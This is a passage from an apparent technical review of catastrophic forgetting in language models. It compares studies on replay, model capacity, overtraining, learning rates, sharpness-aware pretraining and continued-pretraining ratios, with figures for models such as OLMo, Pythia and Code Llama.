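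"Prevents" is a fair description for the larger models but too strong for the smallest. On arXiv, mixing in 1% pretraining data reduces the tiny model's predicted rise in pretraining loss from 0.68 to 0.22 nats, and 5% reduces it to 0.11. The effect is greatest for the most damaging data, DM Mathematics, where the tiny model's rise falls from 1.82 to 0.12.

Injection affected the loss on the new domain so little that Bethune and colleagues left p out of their formula for it. In some runs a little injection lowered that loss, especially for small models, presumably by delaying memorization. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) studied this benefit directly. With 4 million tokens of target data and a model of 150 million parameters, training without replay would have needed up to 1.87 times as much target data to match the loss reached with replay. The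 benefit vanished when most of the target data had already appeared in pretraining.

More recent experiments suggest that the 1% rule does not carry over to heavier training. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of two much larger models on legal text with 10% replay. The loss on general text still rose by 0.125 nats for Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 and by 0.075 nats for Qwen3.5-9B. The Qwen result is harder to interpret because Qwen's pretraining data is not public, so they replayed Nvidia's data instead. For Nemotron they replayed the original data, and its scores on a set of multiple-choice tests also fell by 6.7 points. Under the Apple law, the loss increase for a model this large should have been little more than the constant E.

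Replay also protects some kinds of knowledge less than others. When Thede and colleagues trained the Nemotron model on German, the kinds of knowledge that suffered most without replay also suffered most with replay at a fixed share of 32%. The average loss can look good while particular areas decline. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar gap in models with 1 billion parameters. Replay kept their loss on general web text low but on its own did little to improve the tradeoff between fine-tuning and retention, the study's main measure.

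## Small models pretrained to their capacity: spare room and learning rate

The Apple models all had roughly 100 tokens of pretraining per parameter, so their results could not show whether size or long pretraining protected the larger ones. In May 2026, Martin Marek and five colleagues varied the two separately in *Forgetting in Language Models*. Most of their models had at most 46 million parameters, so pretraining them far beyond the usual amount took little compute. They found that longer pretraining makes a model of a given size easier to overwrite, the opposite of what a fixed overwriting ratio predicts.

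### English models learning Spanish

The simplest comparison is between two 6-million-parameter models pretrained on English web text. One received about 120 million tokens, or 20 per parameter, which is close to the best use of a fixed computing budget. The other received 100 billion, or about 17,000 per parameter. Marek and colleagues then trained both on Spanish, with a penalty for any change in their predictions on English web text. By varying the weight of this penalty, they measured how much English each model lost for a given gain in Spanish.

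The lightly pretrained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily pretrained one gave up English for every gain in Spanish.

A wider sweep showed the same pattern. Each model trained on Spanish until it reached a set loss or had gone through the data 100 times. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target loss but forgot severely. A strong penalty reduced forgetting, but small or heavily pretrained models never reached the target. Among models pretrained to the same English loss, the larger ones forgot less, but they had also been pretrained on fewer tokens, because a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss.

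### How much a model can hold

Marek and colleagues attribute these results to limited capacity. A network with a finite number of parameters can store only so much information, and a small model pretrained for long enough gets close to that limit. It then has to discard old information to store new information.

Two studies put the limit on what a model can memorize at 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which is 1.5 to 3 megabytes for the 6-million-parameter model. The upper part of that range comes from *How much do language models memorize?* by Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025). They trained models on random data, which has no patterns to learn and can only be memorized, and the amount memorized leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The lower part comes from Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who used invented biographies.

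These figures can't be compared directly with tokens per parameter. At a loss of 3.2 nats, typical of models this small, each token carries about 4.6 bits that the model fails to predict. Twenty tokens per parameter therefore amount to about 92 bits per parameter, more than twenty times what even the lightly pretrained model could store. Both models were trained on far more text than they could memorize, but they differ in how much of its usable regularity they had already learned. Marek and colleagues did not measure stored information, and they list their reliance on proxies such as model size and pretraining loss as a limitation.

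The figure of 2 to 4 bits is uncertain, and nobody can yet calculate from a parameter count when a model will be full. A similar test on random labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave about 0.8 bits. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that earlier studies underestimated capacity because they trained too briefly and tuned too little. Allen-Zhu and Li, for example, measured 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training but only 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Basareh and colleagues allowed up to 40,000 repetitions and found that the number of facts a one-layer model can memorize grows exponentially with its width. However, their largest test had only 49,920 facts, and their parameter count leaves out the table of token vectors, which grows with the number of entities.

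Marek and colleagues also trained the small model from scratch on mixtures of English and Spanish until it stopped improving, and no mixture gave a low loss in both languages. Since there was no earlier training to forget, the conflict between the languages must come from what a model of this size can learn. This is the best evidence for a capacity limit in the Spanish experiments, and it doesn't depend on the number of bits.

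### Overtraining

Springer, Goyal and colleagues described a similar effect a year earlier in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) and named it catastrophic overtraining. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, each on the same conversations. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. But after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion checkpoint did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the 2.3-trillion checkpoint, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. Its overall performance dropped to the level of the 1.5-trillion checkpoint. Performance after fine-tuning began to decline beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens of pretraining.

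All these checkpoints came from one run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had also trained at a lower rate. To remove this complication, Springer and colleagues pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the rate to zero by the end of each run. They then fine-tuned every model with the same settings. The longer the pretraining, the more perplexity on web text rose during fine-tuning.

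This is the cleanest evidence so far against a fixed overwriting ratio. Pretraining grew 32-fold while fine-tuning stayed the same, so the ratio of fine-tuning to pretraining fell to a thirty-second, yet forgetting increased. If longer pretraining does not protect a model of fixed size, the protection in the Apple law more likely came from model size or from the lower learning rates of the larger models.

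In a second test, Springer and colleagues added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters instead of training on new data. The noise also did more damage to models with longer pretraining. Noise contains nothing to learn, so competition for storage can't explain this result, though a fuller network may still be more fragile.

They then analyzed a simple network of two linear layers, which learns the patterns in its data one at a time, strongest first. Let σ be the strength of the next pattern, d the width of the network and γ the size of the noise. Learning the pattern lowers the loss by σ², but the noise can now disturb the pattern as well, which adds 2dγ²σ. The net change in the noisy network's loss is

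2dγ²σ − σ² = (2dγ² − σ) × σ

If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a pattern of strength 2 lowers the disturbed network's loss by 3.0, but learning a pattern of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. Once the remaining patterns are weak enough to raise this loss, learning more of them makes the disturbed network worse even though the undisturbed network keeps improving. The network can represent all the patterns exactly, so a shortage of capacity does not cause this overtraining.

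A lower fine-tuning learning rate can offset the extra sensitivity, so the decline doesn't always occur in practice. But even when Springer and colleagues picked the best rate for each new task, longer pretraining eventually worsened perplexity on web text for four of six fine-tuning datasets, and performance on the new task for two. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports a related effect in OLMo checkpoints fine-tuned on math problems, where longer pretraining can make the outcome more sensitive to small disturbances.

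### Forgetting counted in pretraining tokens

Marek and colleagues also express forgetting as a compute multiplier. They pretrained models of several sizes on various amounts of educational web text, trained them on math text until they reached a fixed loss, and measured the web-text loss again. They then worked out how many tokens of pretraining would have given the same web-text loss. A compute multiplier of 90% means the model now predicts web text as well as if it had been pretrained on 10% fewer tokens.

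At a given pretraining loss, larger models kept a higher multiplier. Penalizing changes in predictions on pretraining text had a much larger effect than model size and removed most of the forgetting.

This measure comes closer to a ratio than the others covered so far because it uses the same unit as the training budget. Suppose a model pretrained on 10 billion tokens has a multiplier of 90% after 10 million tokens of later training. It has in effect lost 1 billion tokens of pretraining, so each later token canceled 100 earlier ones on average. If that ratio were the same for all models, we could calculate how much later training would wipe out a given amount of pretraining.

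But the exchange rate varies with model size, pretraining length and replay. The multiplier also depends on where a model stands on its learning curve. Suppose every tenfold increase in tokens halves the gap between a model's loss and the lowest loss it could reach. The same rise of 0.1 nats then has very different effects:

| Pretraining tokens | Gap before later training | Gap after | Compute multiplier |
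|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.4 nats | 0.5 nats | 48% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 nats | 0.3 nats | 26% |
| 100 billion | 0.1 nats | 0.2 nats | 10% |

A low multiplier can therefore mean either serious damage or a small rise in loss late in pretraining. Like the pretraining loss it is based on, it doesn't show which abilities the model has lost.

### Learning rates, steps and curvature

Forgetting depends on learning rate as well as capacity. Marek and colleagues pretrained 6-million-parameter models on English at different learning rates, all to a loss of 3.2 nats, then fine-tuned them at different rates until they all reached the same loss on Spanish. A high rate in pretraining and a low rate in fine-tuning each reduced forgetting, with or without replay.

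Lowering the fine-tuning learning rate reduces forgetting only down to a certain rate. Below that, halving the rate doubles the number of steps needed to reach the target, and the model forgets just as much. The product of learning rate and steps then stays constant (1,000 steps at 10⁻⁴ and 10,000 steps at 10⁻⁵ both give 0.1), and the parameters follow nearly the same path in smaller steps. This somewhat supports comparing training stages, such as those of OLMo 2, by the sum of their learning rates, but the evidence comes from one task and one very small model.

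Rofin and colleagues propose an explanation for why high learning rates do more damage in fine-tuning. They measured individual fine-tuning steps on OLMo and found that the shift in its internal representations away from the pretrained ones grew in proportion to the learning rate, while the improvement in loss on the new data grew less than proportionally. A high rate therefore changes the representations more for the same improvement on the new task. Raising the rate again for later training, known as re-warming, brings back some of the risk of damage. In bilingual models, the rate also affects whether a language is suppressed or erased.

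The effect of the pretraining rate involves curvature, or sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises when the parameters move away from where pretraining left them. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate forgetting as

forgetting ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × curvature in the direction of movement

Under the formula, doubling the distance quadruples forgetting, and doubling the curvature doubles it. In tests, the formula usually overestimated forgetting, especially after long pretraining or at high fine-tuning learning rates, so it works better as a rough upper limit than as a forecast.

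High learning rates limit curvature because large steps make training unstable in sharp regions. Pretraining usually ends with a long decline in the learning rate, which lets the model settle into sharper regions. Rofin and colleagues attribute overtraining to this decline. Their explanation may fit Springer's experiments, since a longer pretraining run with a gradual decline also spends more steps at low rates.

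Watts and colleagues tested the idea by pretraining models of 20, 60 and 150 million parameters on 4 to 192 billion tokens, using either a standard optimizer or sharpness-aware minimization. Before each update, sharpness-aware minimization shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original parameters. This favors regions where nearby parameter values also give a low loss, but it roughly doubles the computation per step.

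The two optimizers differed most in 60-million-parameter models pretrained on 192 billion tokens and then fine-tuned on code. At the same loss on code, the loss on web text had risen by 0.5 with the standard optimizer and by 0.1 with the sharpness-aware one. Fine-tuning used at most 10 million tokens, or one for every 19,200 in pretraining. A rise of 0.5 at such a low ratio is hard to reconcile with a turning point near equal amounts of pretraining and fine-tuning. Model size and both token counts were the same for the two optimizers, so much of the forgetting came from how the model had been optimized.

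Watts and colleagues compared models with the same pretraining loss and found that those trained with the sharpness-aware method forgot less. They matched the loss because the method might train more slowly, which would leave the model at an earlier and less sensitive stage.

Higher peak learning rates also reduced forgetting, even when they made the pretrained model worse. Reducing the rate over the last 5% of training, the shortest period tried, gave the best balance of learning and forgetting, whereas 20% gave the best pretrained model. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) similarly found, in nine models with 1 billion parameters, that the best pretrained model was not always the best after fine-tuning.

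These experiments weaken the capacity argument but don't refute it. Capacity probably sets a minimum amount of forgetting for a small, heavily pretrained model, and the optimizer, the learning rates and the penalty on old predictions determine how much more it forgets.

### Replay without the old data

Most developers of open models don't release their pretraining data, so others can't replay it. Marek and colleagues had the model produce its own replacement. Before fine-tuning, they froze a copy of the model and sampled text from it. Training then minimized

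loss on new data + λ × replay loss

where λ sets the strength of the protection. For the replay loss they tried ordinary next-token prediction and the KL divergence from the frozen copy. On text that the frozen copy wrote itself, the two differ on average only by a constant, so they push the parameters in the same direction. KL divergence gives less noisy updates because it compares the full set of token probabilities instead of a single sampled token.

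The experiment used a model with 205 million parameters, pretrained on 30 billion tokens of web text and then trained on 10 million tokens of math, about 1/3,000 as many. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned the math well but forgot web text. It forgot least with KL replay, and replaying its own samples worked as well as replaying real pretraining data. With LoRA, it learned less math and forgot more web text than with ordinary fine-tuning. All methods used the same low learning rate, which may have put LoRA at a disadvantage.

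Marek and colleagues started each sampled text with a label for the corpus it imitated. They explain that a single general label wouldn't show which corpus to expect, so the model's pretraining loss would rise even if it had forgotten nothing. Some of the forgetting measured in other studies may similarly come from a change in what kind of text the model predicts, which would be closer to suppression than to erasure.

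The method also worked on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a released model already trained as an assistant. Given only the marker that opens a text, it could still produce text like its pretraining data, including the title of a medical trial, a passage on the history of Cinderella and the start of a Python program. Marek and colleagues then taught it Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, from about 200,000 examples. A KL penalty almost eliminated the loss of accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge, whether the replay text came from the model or from OLMo 3's public pretraining data. But ordinary next-token training on the OLMo text caused more forgetting than no replay, probably because it was another new kind of text for Llama.

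Replay, which mixes pretraining text into fine-tuning, also helps with overtraining. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) used the same OLMo-1B checkpoints to test replay and, separately, a gradual shift from the pretraining objective to the fine-tuning one. Both reduced the harm from long pretraining compared with an abrupt switch.

### From millions of parameters to billions

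Tokens per parameter offer a rough way to compare these experiments with larger models. The figures below use nominal model sizes.

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million parameters (Marek and colleagues) | 120 million | 20 | Learned Spanish without losing English, with KL penalty |
| 6 million parameters (Marek and colleagues) | 100 billion | 17,000 | Gave up English for every gain in Spanish |
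| OLMo-1B (Springer and colleagues) | 2.5 trillion | 2,500 | Further pretraining began to hurt after fine-tuning |
| OLMo-2-7B (Springer and colleagues) | 3 trillion | 430 | No such decline |
| Llama-3-8B | 15 trillion | 1,900 | Not tested |

The two OLMo results fit a threshold of roughly 2,500 tokens per parameter, which a 7-billion-parameter model would reach after about 17 trillion tokens. But two models are too few to establish a threshold, and it may change with model size. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) studied a related problem, the declining ability to learn something new, in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* They trained models on eight languages in rotation, with 40 billion tokens per cycle, and after each cycle tested how quickly a copy could learn Vietnamese. A model with 5 million parameters began to decline after the first cycle,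 or 8,000 tokens per parameter, and one with 83 million after the seventh, or about 3,400. Larger models trained on more tokens before declining, but fewer per parameter. If overtraining behaves the same way, tests on small models would overestimate how many tokens per parameter large models can train on safely.

The effects of optimization partly carry over to models with 1 billion parameters. Watts and colleagues took OLMo-2-1B, pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, and used the sharpness-aware method only for a further 50 billion tokens of mid-training. After fine-tuning to the same loss as a standard version, it had forgotten 31% less on one set of math data, 22% less on another and 35% less on instruction data. It did no better on music data, and the researchers don't know why. These reductions are much smaller than the 80% seen at 60 million parameters, but here sharpness-aware training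 covered only the last stage, and the researchers measured forgetting as a drop in benchmark scores instead of a rise in loss.

Neither Springer and colleagues nor Watts and colleagues tested reinforcement learning, which both leave to future work. The low learning rates common in reinforcement learning should limit forgetting, but a long run takes many steps, which could increase it, and none of these experiments shows which effect is larger.

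## Continued pretraining on as many tokens as the original run

A run with a training ratio of one should show whether pretrained behavior disappears once later training matches pretraining in size. Most of the experiments so far used far lower ratios.

In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) tested whether developers can update a model on new data without starting from scratch. They pretrained models with 405 million and 10 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, then trained them on the same number of tokens from SlimPajama, a newer English collection. Developers of released models, including DeepSeek, soon adopted their recipe.

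### Re-warming the learning rate

In the first stage of these runs, the learning rate rose to a peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 1% of steps, then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. A model that continues training at this low final rate adapts poorly to a new corpus. Re-warming raises the rate back to its peak when the new corpus begins, and re-decaying lowers it again by the end.

This makes the second stage much longer and more intensive than later training usually is. It took about 132,000 steps, and the learning rates over those steps sum to about 22. That is roughly 25 times the sum for OLMo 2's mid-training and more than 8,000 times the sum for OLMo 2's reinforcement learning.

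Ibrahim and colleagues tried peak learning rates of half, one and two times the original peak. Models trained with higher peaks learned more and forgot more, while a model trained at a constant rate, equal to the low final rate, forgot least. The length of the warm-up made little difference after 50 billion tokens.

Ibrahim and colleagues also re-warmed a model and continued training on the Pile itself, so the data did not change. With the original peak learning rate, the loss on the Pile still rose by 0.1 nats before recovering. When training continued on SlimPajama instead, the rise peaked at 0.35 nats, so more than a quarter of that early damage may have come from the learning rate alone. Keeping the rate constant when moving from one dataset to the next avoided most of the damage, though they tested this only on successive portions of the same corpus.

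### Old and new losses at a ratio of one

| Training | Pile loss, 405M | SlimPajama loss, 405M | Pile loss, 10B | SlimPajama loss, 10B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile only | 2.17 | 2.70 | 1.75 | 2.24 |
| SlimPajama only | 2.51 | 2.53 | 2.08 | 2.05 |
| Pile, then SlimPajama | 2.44 | 2.50 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Pile, then SlimPajama with 5% replay | 2.23 | 2.51 | 1.79 | 2.00 |
| Both together | 2.17 | 2.53 | 1.72 | 2.02 |

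Each single-corpus model was trained on 300 billion tokens, and the jointly trained models were trained on 600 billion. Replayed text took the place of new text, so replay did not lengthen the run.

Without replay, the 10-billion-parameter model lost 0.23 nats on the Pile, which raises its perplexity there by about 26%. The smaller model lost 0.27. The SlimPajama-only models make it possible to calculate the share lost, L, as the first section defined it, because they are randomly initialized models with the same later training:

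10 billion parameters: (1.98 − 1.75) / (2.08 − 1.75) = 0.70

405 million parameters: (2.44 − 2.17) / (2.51 − 2.17) = 0.79

Both models had therefore lost more than half, but not all, of what this measure tracks. But the measure covers only the small advantage that the Pile gives over SlimPajama. SlimPajama takes about 79% of its tokens from web pages and the rest from code, scientific papers, books, Wikipedia and a question-and-answer site. The Pile covers all of these too, so training on SlimPajama partly works as replay. The larger model's average on 13 benchmark scores rose from 43.5% to 47.5%. A trait that only the old corpus teaches could be forgotten much more, but these two corpora are too similar to test that.

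Replaying some of the original data reduces forgetting even when the second stage is as long as the original run. When 5% of the second stage, or 15 billion tokens, comes from the Pile, the share lost falls to 0.12 for the larger model and 0.18 for the smaller. Loss on SlimPajama stays within 0.01 of its value without replay.

Forgetting did not grow steadily with the ratio either. The smaller model's loss on the Pile peaked early in the second stage at about 2.52, as high as the final loss of the model that had never seen the Pile. It then fell to 2.44 while the model trained only on SlimPajama and the learning rate declined. The share lost fell from about 1 at the peak to 0.79 at the end.

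Model size reduced forgetting less than the Apple law would suggest. Both models had the same number of pretraining tokens and the same peak learning rate, so only size differed between them, unlike in the Apple study. The larger model has 24 times as many parameters but forgot only about 15% less. With the exponents for arXiv and Wikipedia, that size difference would shrink the size-dependent part of the Apple law five- to tenfold. However, the law was not meant for 300 billion new tokens, and the Apple study's fine-tuning runs used a much lower learning rate relative to their peak.

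Ibrahim and colleagues ran each setting only once. The losses averaged over the final steps are very stable, but how much results would vary between runs is unknown.

### German after English

The 405-million-parameter model was also trained further on 200 billion tokens of German web text, 0.67 times as many tokens as in its original run. Its loss on the Pile rose from 2.17 to 3.56, which quadrupled its perplexity. A model of the same size trained only on German had a loss of 3.97, so the continued model lost 0.77 of the original model's advantage over the German-only model. Accuracy on the English benchmarks fell from 34.0% to 29.2%, compared with 27.7% for the German-only model, which gives nearly the same share.

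The share is close to the 0.79 for SlimPajama even though the rise in loss is five times as large. One could read the two as evidence for a common half-loss point somewhere below a ratio of 0.67. Replay rules out a fixed one, because it moves the loss across most of the range at a constant ratio:

| Old text in the second stage | Pile loss after SlimPajama | Pile loss after German | German loss |
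|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.44 | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.26 | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.23 | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.21 | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 25% | not tested | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.16 | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| Joint training | 2.17 | 2.26 | 1.25 |

Replaying 1% old text nearly prevented forgetting in the larger Apple fine-tuning runs, but it removed only about half of the forgetting caused by training on German. The model's loss on the Pile still ended 0.66 nats higher. Ibrahim and colleagues preferred 25% replay for German because it matched the average loss of joint training while leaving more room for new text.

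Joint training also shows that little of this forgetting comes from limited capacity. The jointly trained model reached a loss of 2.26 on the Pile, only 0.09 worse than the Pile-only model, so a network of this size can hold nearly all of what it learned from the Pile together with German. The remaining 1.3 nats of forgetting come from training on the two corpora one after the other.

### Up to 50 billion tokens of math

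In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of continued pretraining. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of educational web text, then trained it on up to 50 billion tokens of mathematical text, 0.31 times as many as in the original run. The second stage used the same learning-rate schedule as the first, so it warmed the learning rate up again. They reported average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests of commonsense and science rather than loss on general text. The pretrained model scored 52.3% on these tests.

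Accuracy on those tests fell gradually as the amount of math increased. Mixing in 8 billion tokens of the original web text kept accuracy higher, however much math was used. The suite also contains 4-billion-parameter models, but Qi and colleagues varied the amount of math only for the smaller size.

Continued pretraining on math caused forgetting on one set of general tests but improved scores on another. For the second set, the researchers fine-tuned the model on worked math solutions after each amount of continued pretraining, then tested it on reasoning about code, logic, tables and everyday facts. These scores improved up to about 32 billion tokens of math and then leveled off.

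The best amount of replay is less certain than the paper's advice of "around 5%" suggests. These are the scores on grade-school math problems after fine-tuning:

| Continued pretraining | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0% |
| 50 billion tokens of math | 19.3% |
| 48.4 billion of math, 1.6 billion of web text | 16.2% |
| 42 billion of math, 8 billion of web text | 21.0% |
| 34 billion of math, 16 billion of web text | 15.2% |

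Eight billion tokens are 5% of the original pretraining but 16% of the continued pretraining. The best mixture scored 1.7 points higher than pure math, but this could be chance, because the test has only about 1,300 problems and a little replay did worse than none.

In *EvoLM*, Qi and colleagues pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 to 320 billion tokens, then continued pretraining each on the same 50 billion tokens, so the ratio of continued to original pretraining tokens ranges from 2.5 down to 0.16. But they reported only how well these models reasoned after further training, so their results don't show what the models forgot during continued pretraining. They released the models, so others could measure this.

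Checkpoints from one long run may be poor substitutes for separately pretrained models. Qi and colleagues compared a model fully pretrained on 40 billion tokens with the 40-billion-token checkpoint of a longer run. The two were almost equal before fine-tuning, but afterwards the fully pretrained model solved 18.0% of the easiest competition problems at least once in 16 attempts, while the checkpoint solved 9.4%. A comparison of training ratios that uses checkpoints may therefore partly measure the effect of unfinished learning-rate schedules.

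### Tokens that the new data never contains

The German runs raise the question of where in the network such large losses arise. Han and colleagues, whose Korean experiment showed how much one optimizer setting can do, trace much of the loss to the output layer. This layer holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The model compares the vector with a summary of the preceding text, h, to get the token's probability p. During training, the gradient for the vector is

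(p − 1) × h if the token comes next in the text,

p × h if it does not.

If an English token never appears in Korean text, training on that text only pushes the token's probability down. Each push is tiny because the probability p is tiny, but the pushes all point in much the same direction.

Adam, the optimizer behind most language models, then enlarges them. Its step is

learning rate × (average recent gradient) / (typical gradient size + ε)

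Dividing by the typical gradient size means that small, consistent gradients still produce nearly full-sized steps. The constant ε is normally 10⁻⁸, which is usually too small to have much effect. If the typical gradient size for an output parameter is 5 × 10⁻⁸, within the range that Han and colleagues measured, the step keeps 83% of its full size with the normal ε and 0.05% with an ε of 10⁻⁴. Most other parameters have much larger gradients, so Han and colleagues raise ε only in the output layer.

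They tested where forgetting arises by freezing groups of parameters during training. Freezing the output parameters with the smallest gradients removed 31% to 51% of forgetting in five of the six settings, without reducing learning of Korean. Freezing input parameters with similarly small gradients had almost no effect. Raising ε removed 39% to 68% of forgetting in seven settings, with models of up to 12 billion parameters. The exception was the smallest model, whose training collapsed at its best learning rate.

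Before training, one can count how often the next token in old text is rare in the new data, meaning that it appears there fewer than 1,000 times. This share predicted the order of forgetting in Pythia, a family of models pretrained on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile:

| New text, 40 million tokens | Old-text positions with a rare token | Forgetting, 410M | Forgetting, 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
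| Math | 33.9% | 0.043 nats | 0.056 nats |
| Code | 55.9% | 0.080 nats | 0.083 nats |
| Korean | 63.2% | 0.657 nats | 0.512 nats |

The Korean runs used a learning rate about three times higher, which exaggerates the jump. At that higher rate, code caused 0.325 nats of forgetting in the smaller model, half as much as Korean did. The count also only ranks new datasets for one model and doesn't predict how much different models forget.

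In the code runs, raising the learning rate from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ increased forgetting fourfold, from 0.080 to 0.325 nats. Training on 400 million tokens instead of 40 million at the higher rate increased it fourfold again, to 1.27 nats. In a larger Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, forgetting leveled off during training on Korean. The loss on old text had risen by 0.31 nats after 80 million tokens and was still at that level after 160 million.

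Together with the SlimPajama result, these numbers make a fixed ratio unlikely. Pythia-410M and the smaller model of Ibrahim and colleagues are almost the same size and were pretrained on the same corpus. Pythia-410M's loss on old text rose by about 0.66 nats after 40 million tokens of Korean, while the other model's rose by 0.27 after 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, 7,500 times as many. The two studies measured this loss on different samples, but that can't plausibly explain the gap.

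Moving the output vectors back after training reversed less than 5% of the forgetting. Han and colleagues found that the vectors of absent tokens had shifted mostly in one shared direction, with smaller individual shifts. Undoing the shared shift damaged the model's Korean and barely changed the forgetting. Undoing the individual shifts made forgetting 1.6 to 2.4 times worse, so those shifts had been compensating for part of the damage. The forgetting was therefore not just a simple bias masking intact predictions. If the old predictions were only suppressed, a little retraining on English should bring them back quickly, but this remains untested.

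The output layer contributes much less to forgetting when the new text uses familiar words. In fine-tuning on English instructions, raising ε for that layer removed only 6% to 15% of the forgetting, and most of the rest came from layers that also store what the model newly learned.

### Replaying what the model is forgetting

A fixed share of replay treats all old text alike, although some of it needs little protection. Thede and colleagues instead let old and new text compete for places in each batch. Every candidate gets a score:

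score of old text = current loss − loss of the original model

score of new text = current loss − loss of a specialist trained only on the new data

The first score measures what the model has forgotten, and the second measures what it has yet to learn. The highest-scoring half of the candidates enters the batch. Replay started near zero, because the model had not forgotten anything yet, and reached 19% to 32% of the batch late in training.

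In training on legal text, the 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model's general loss rose by 0.071 nats with the method, compared with 0.125 nats with 10% fixed replay, and the model learned the new material equally well. In training on German, the kinds of text that the model forgot most without replay appeared in batches up to 2.1 times as often as their share of the old data would predict. Batches chosen by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model also reduced forgetting in a 35-billion-parameter one about as much as 32% fixed replay did, which suggests that models of different sizes forget similar material. The method requires extra computation because the model must score twice as much text as it trains on.

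Training on German without replay raised the general loss by 0.42 nats in a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, 0.44 in a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 0.48 in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. The two largest activate only about 3 billion parameters for each token, so their total size overstates the capacity they use for each prediction. All three increases exceed the 0.23 nats that Ibrahim and colleagues found in a 10-billion-parameter model trained on as many new tokens as in pretraining, even though the new data here was far smaller relative to pretraining. Thede and colleagues put the new data at about 5 billion tokens and the pretraining of their 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model at about 20 trillion, a ratio of 0.00025.

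They also work out how an ideal learner, using exact Bayesian updating, would respond to such unequal amounts of data. The order of the data would make no difference and each token would count equally as evidence, so the ratio of new to old tokens would determine how much the new data displaces the old. The old corpus would outweigh the new one by about 4,000 to 1, and the loss on old text would barely change. Gradient training gives recent data far more weight than that, and the weight depends on the learning rate, the optimizer and the share of old data replayed.

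## Released code and math models: how large their continued pretraining was

Developers often specialize a general model by continuing its pretraining on code or mathematics. Some of these runs add hundreds of times more text than the 5 billion tokens that Thede and colleagues used, which shows how high the training ratio has gone in practice. There is little evidence of what the models lost, because the developers were building products rather than measuring forgetting.

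Meta built Code Llama from Llama 2 in 2023. Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) report its token counts, data mix and learning rates in *Code Llama*. The other figures below are secondhand. *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers* (2025) gives sizes for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math. Faroz (2025), in *Domain-Adaptive Continued Pre-Training of Small Language Models*, summarizes results for a 15-billion-parameter Nvidia model and for FinPythia, a version of Pythia trained further on financial text.

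| Model | Original tokens | Added tokens | Training ratio | General text in the mix | Peak learning rate | General score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | 2 trillion | 500 billion | 0.25 | 7% | same as Llama 2 | GSM8K 14.7%, 13.0% |
| Code Llama 13B | 2 trillion | 500 billion | 0.25 | 7% | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | GSM8K 24.2%, 20.8% |
| Code Llama 34B | 2 trillion | 500 billion | 0.25 | 7% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | GSM8K 42.2%, 32.7% |
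| Code Llama 70B | 2 trillion | 1 trillion | 0.50 | 7% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 18 trillion | over 5.5 trillion | 0.31 | 10% or 20% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 18 trillion | over 1 trillion | 0.06 | – | – | – |
| Nvidia 15B | 8 trillion | 1 trillion | 0.13 | – | – | MMLU 59.3%, 65.3% |
| FinPythia 6.9B | about 300 billion | 23.9 billion | 0.08 | – | – | MMLU roughly unchanged |

A dash means the source gives no figure. GSM8K is a set of school math word problems, and MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the source gives a 7:2:1 mix of code, math and text, but it is unclear whether text is the 2 or the 1.

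### Code Llama in full

For the three smaller sizes the ratio is simple to compute:

500 billion / 2,000 billion = 0.25

Of the 500 billion tokens in Code Llama's continued pretraining, 85% (425 billion) were code, 8% (40 billion) were text about code, such as programming questions and answers, and 7% (35 billion) were general text. Meta included the general text, a form of replay, to help the model keep its language skills. Llama 2's pretraining contained 80 billion tokens of code, less than a fifth of what Code Llama added.

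Training went through the code about twice and the text about code 1.4 times. Counting each distinct token once gives about 270 billion tokens and a ratio of 0.14.

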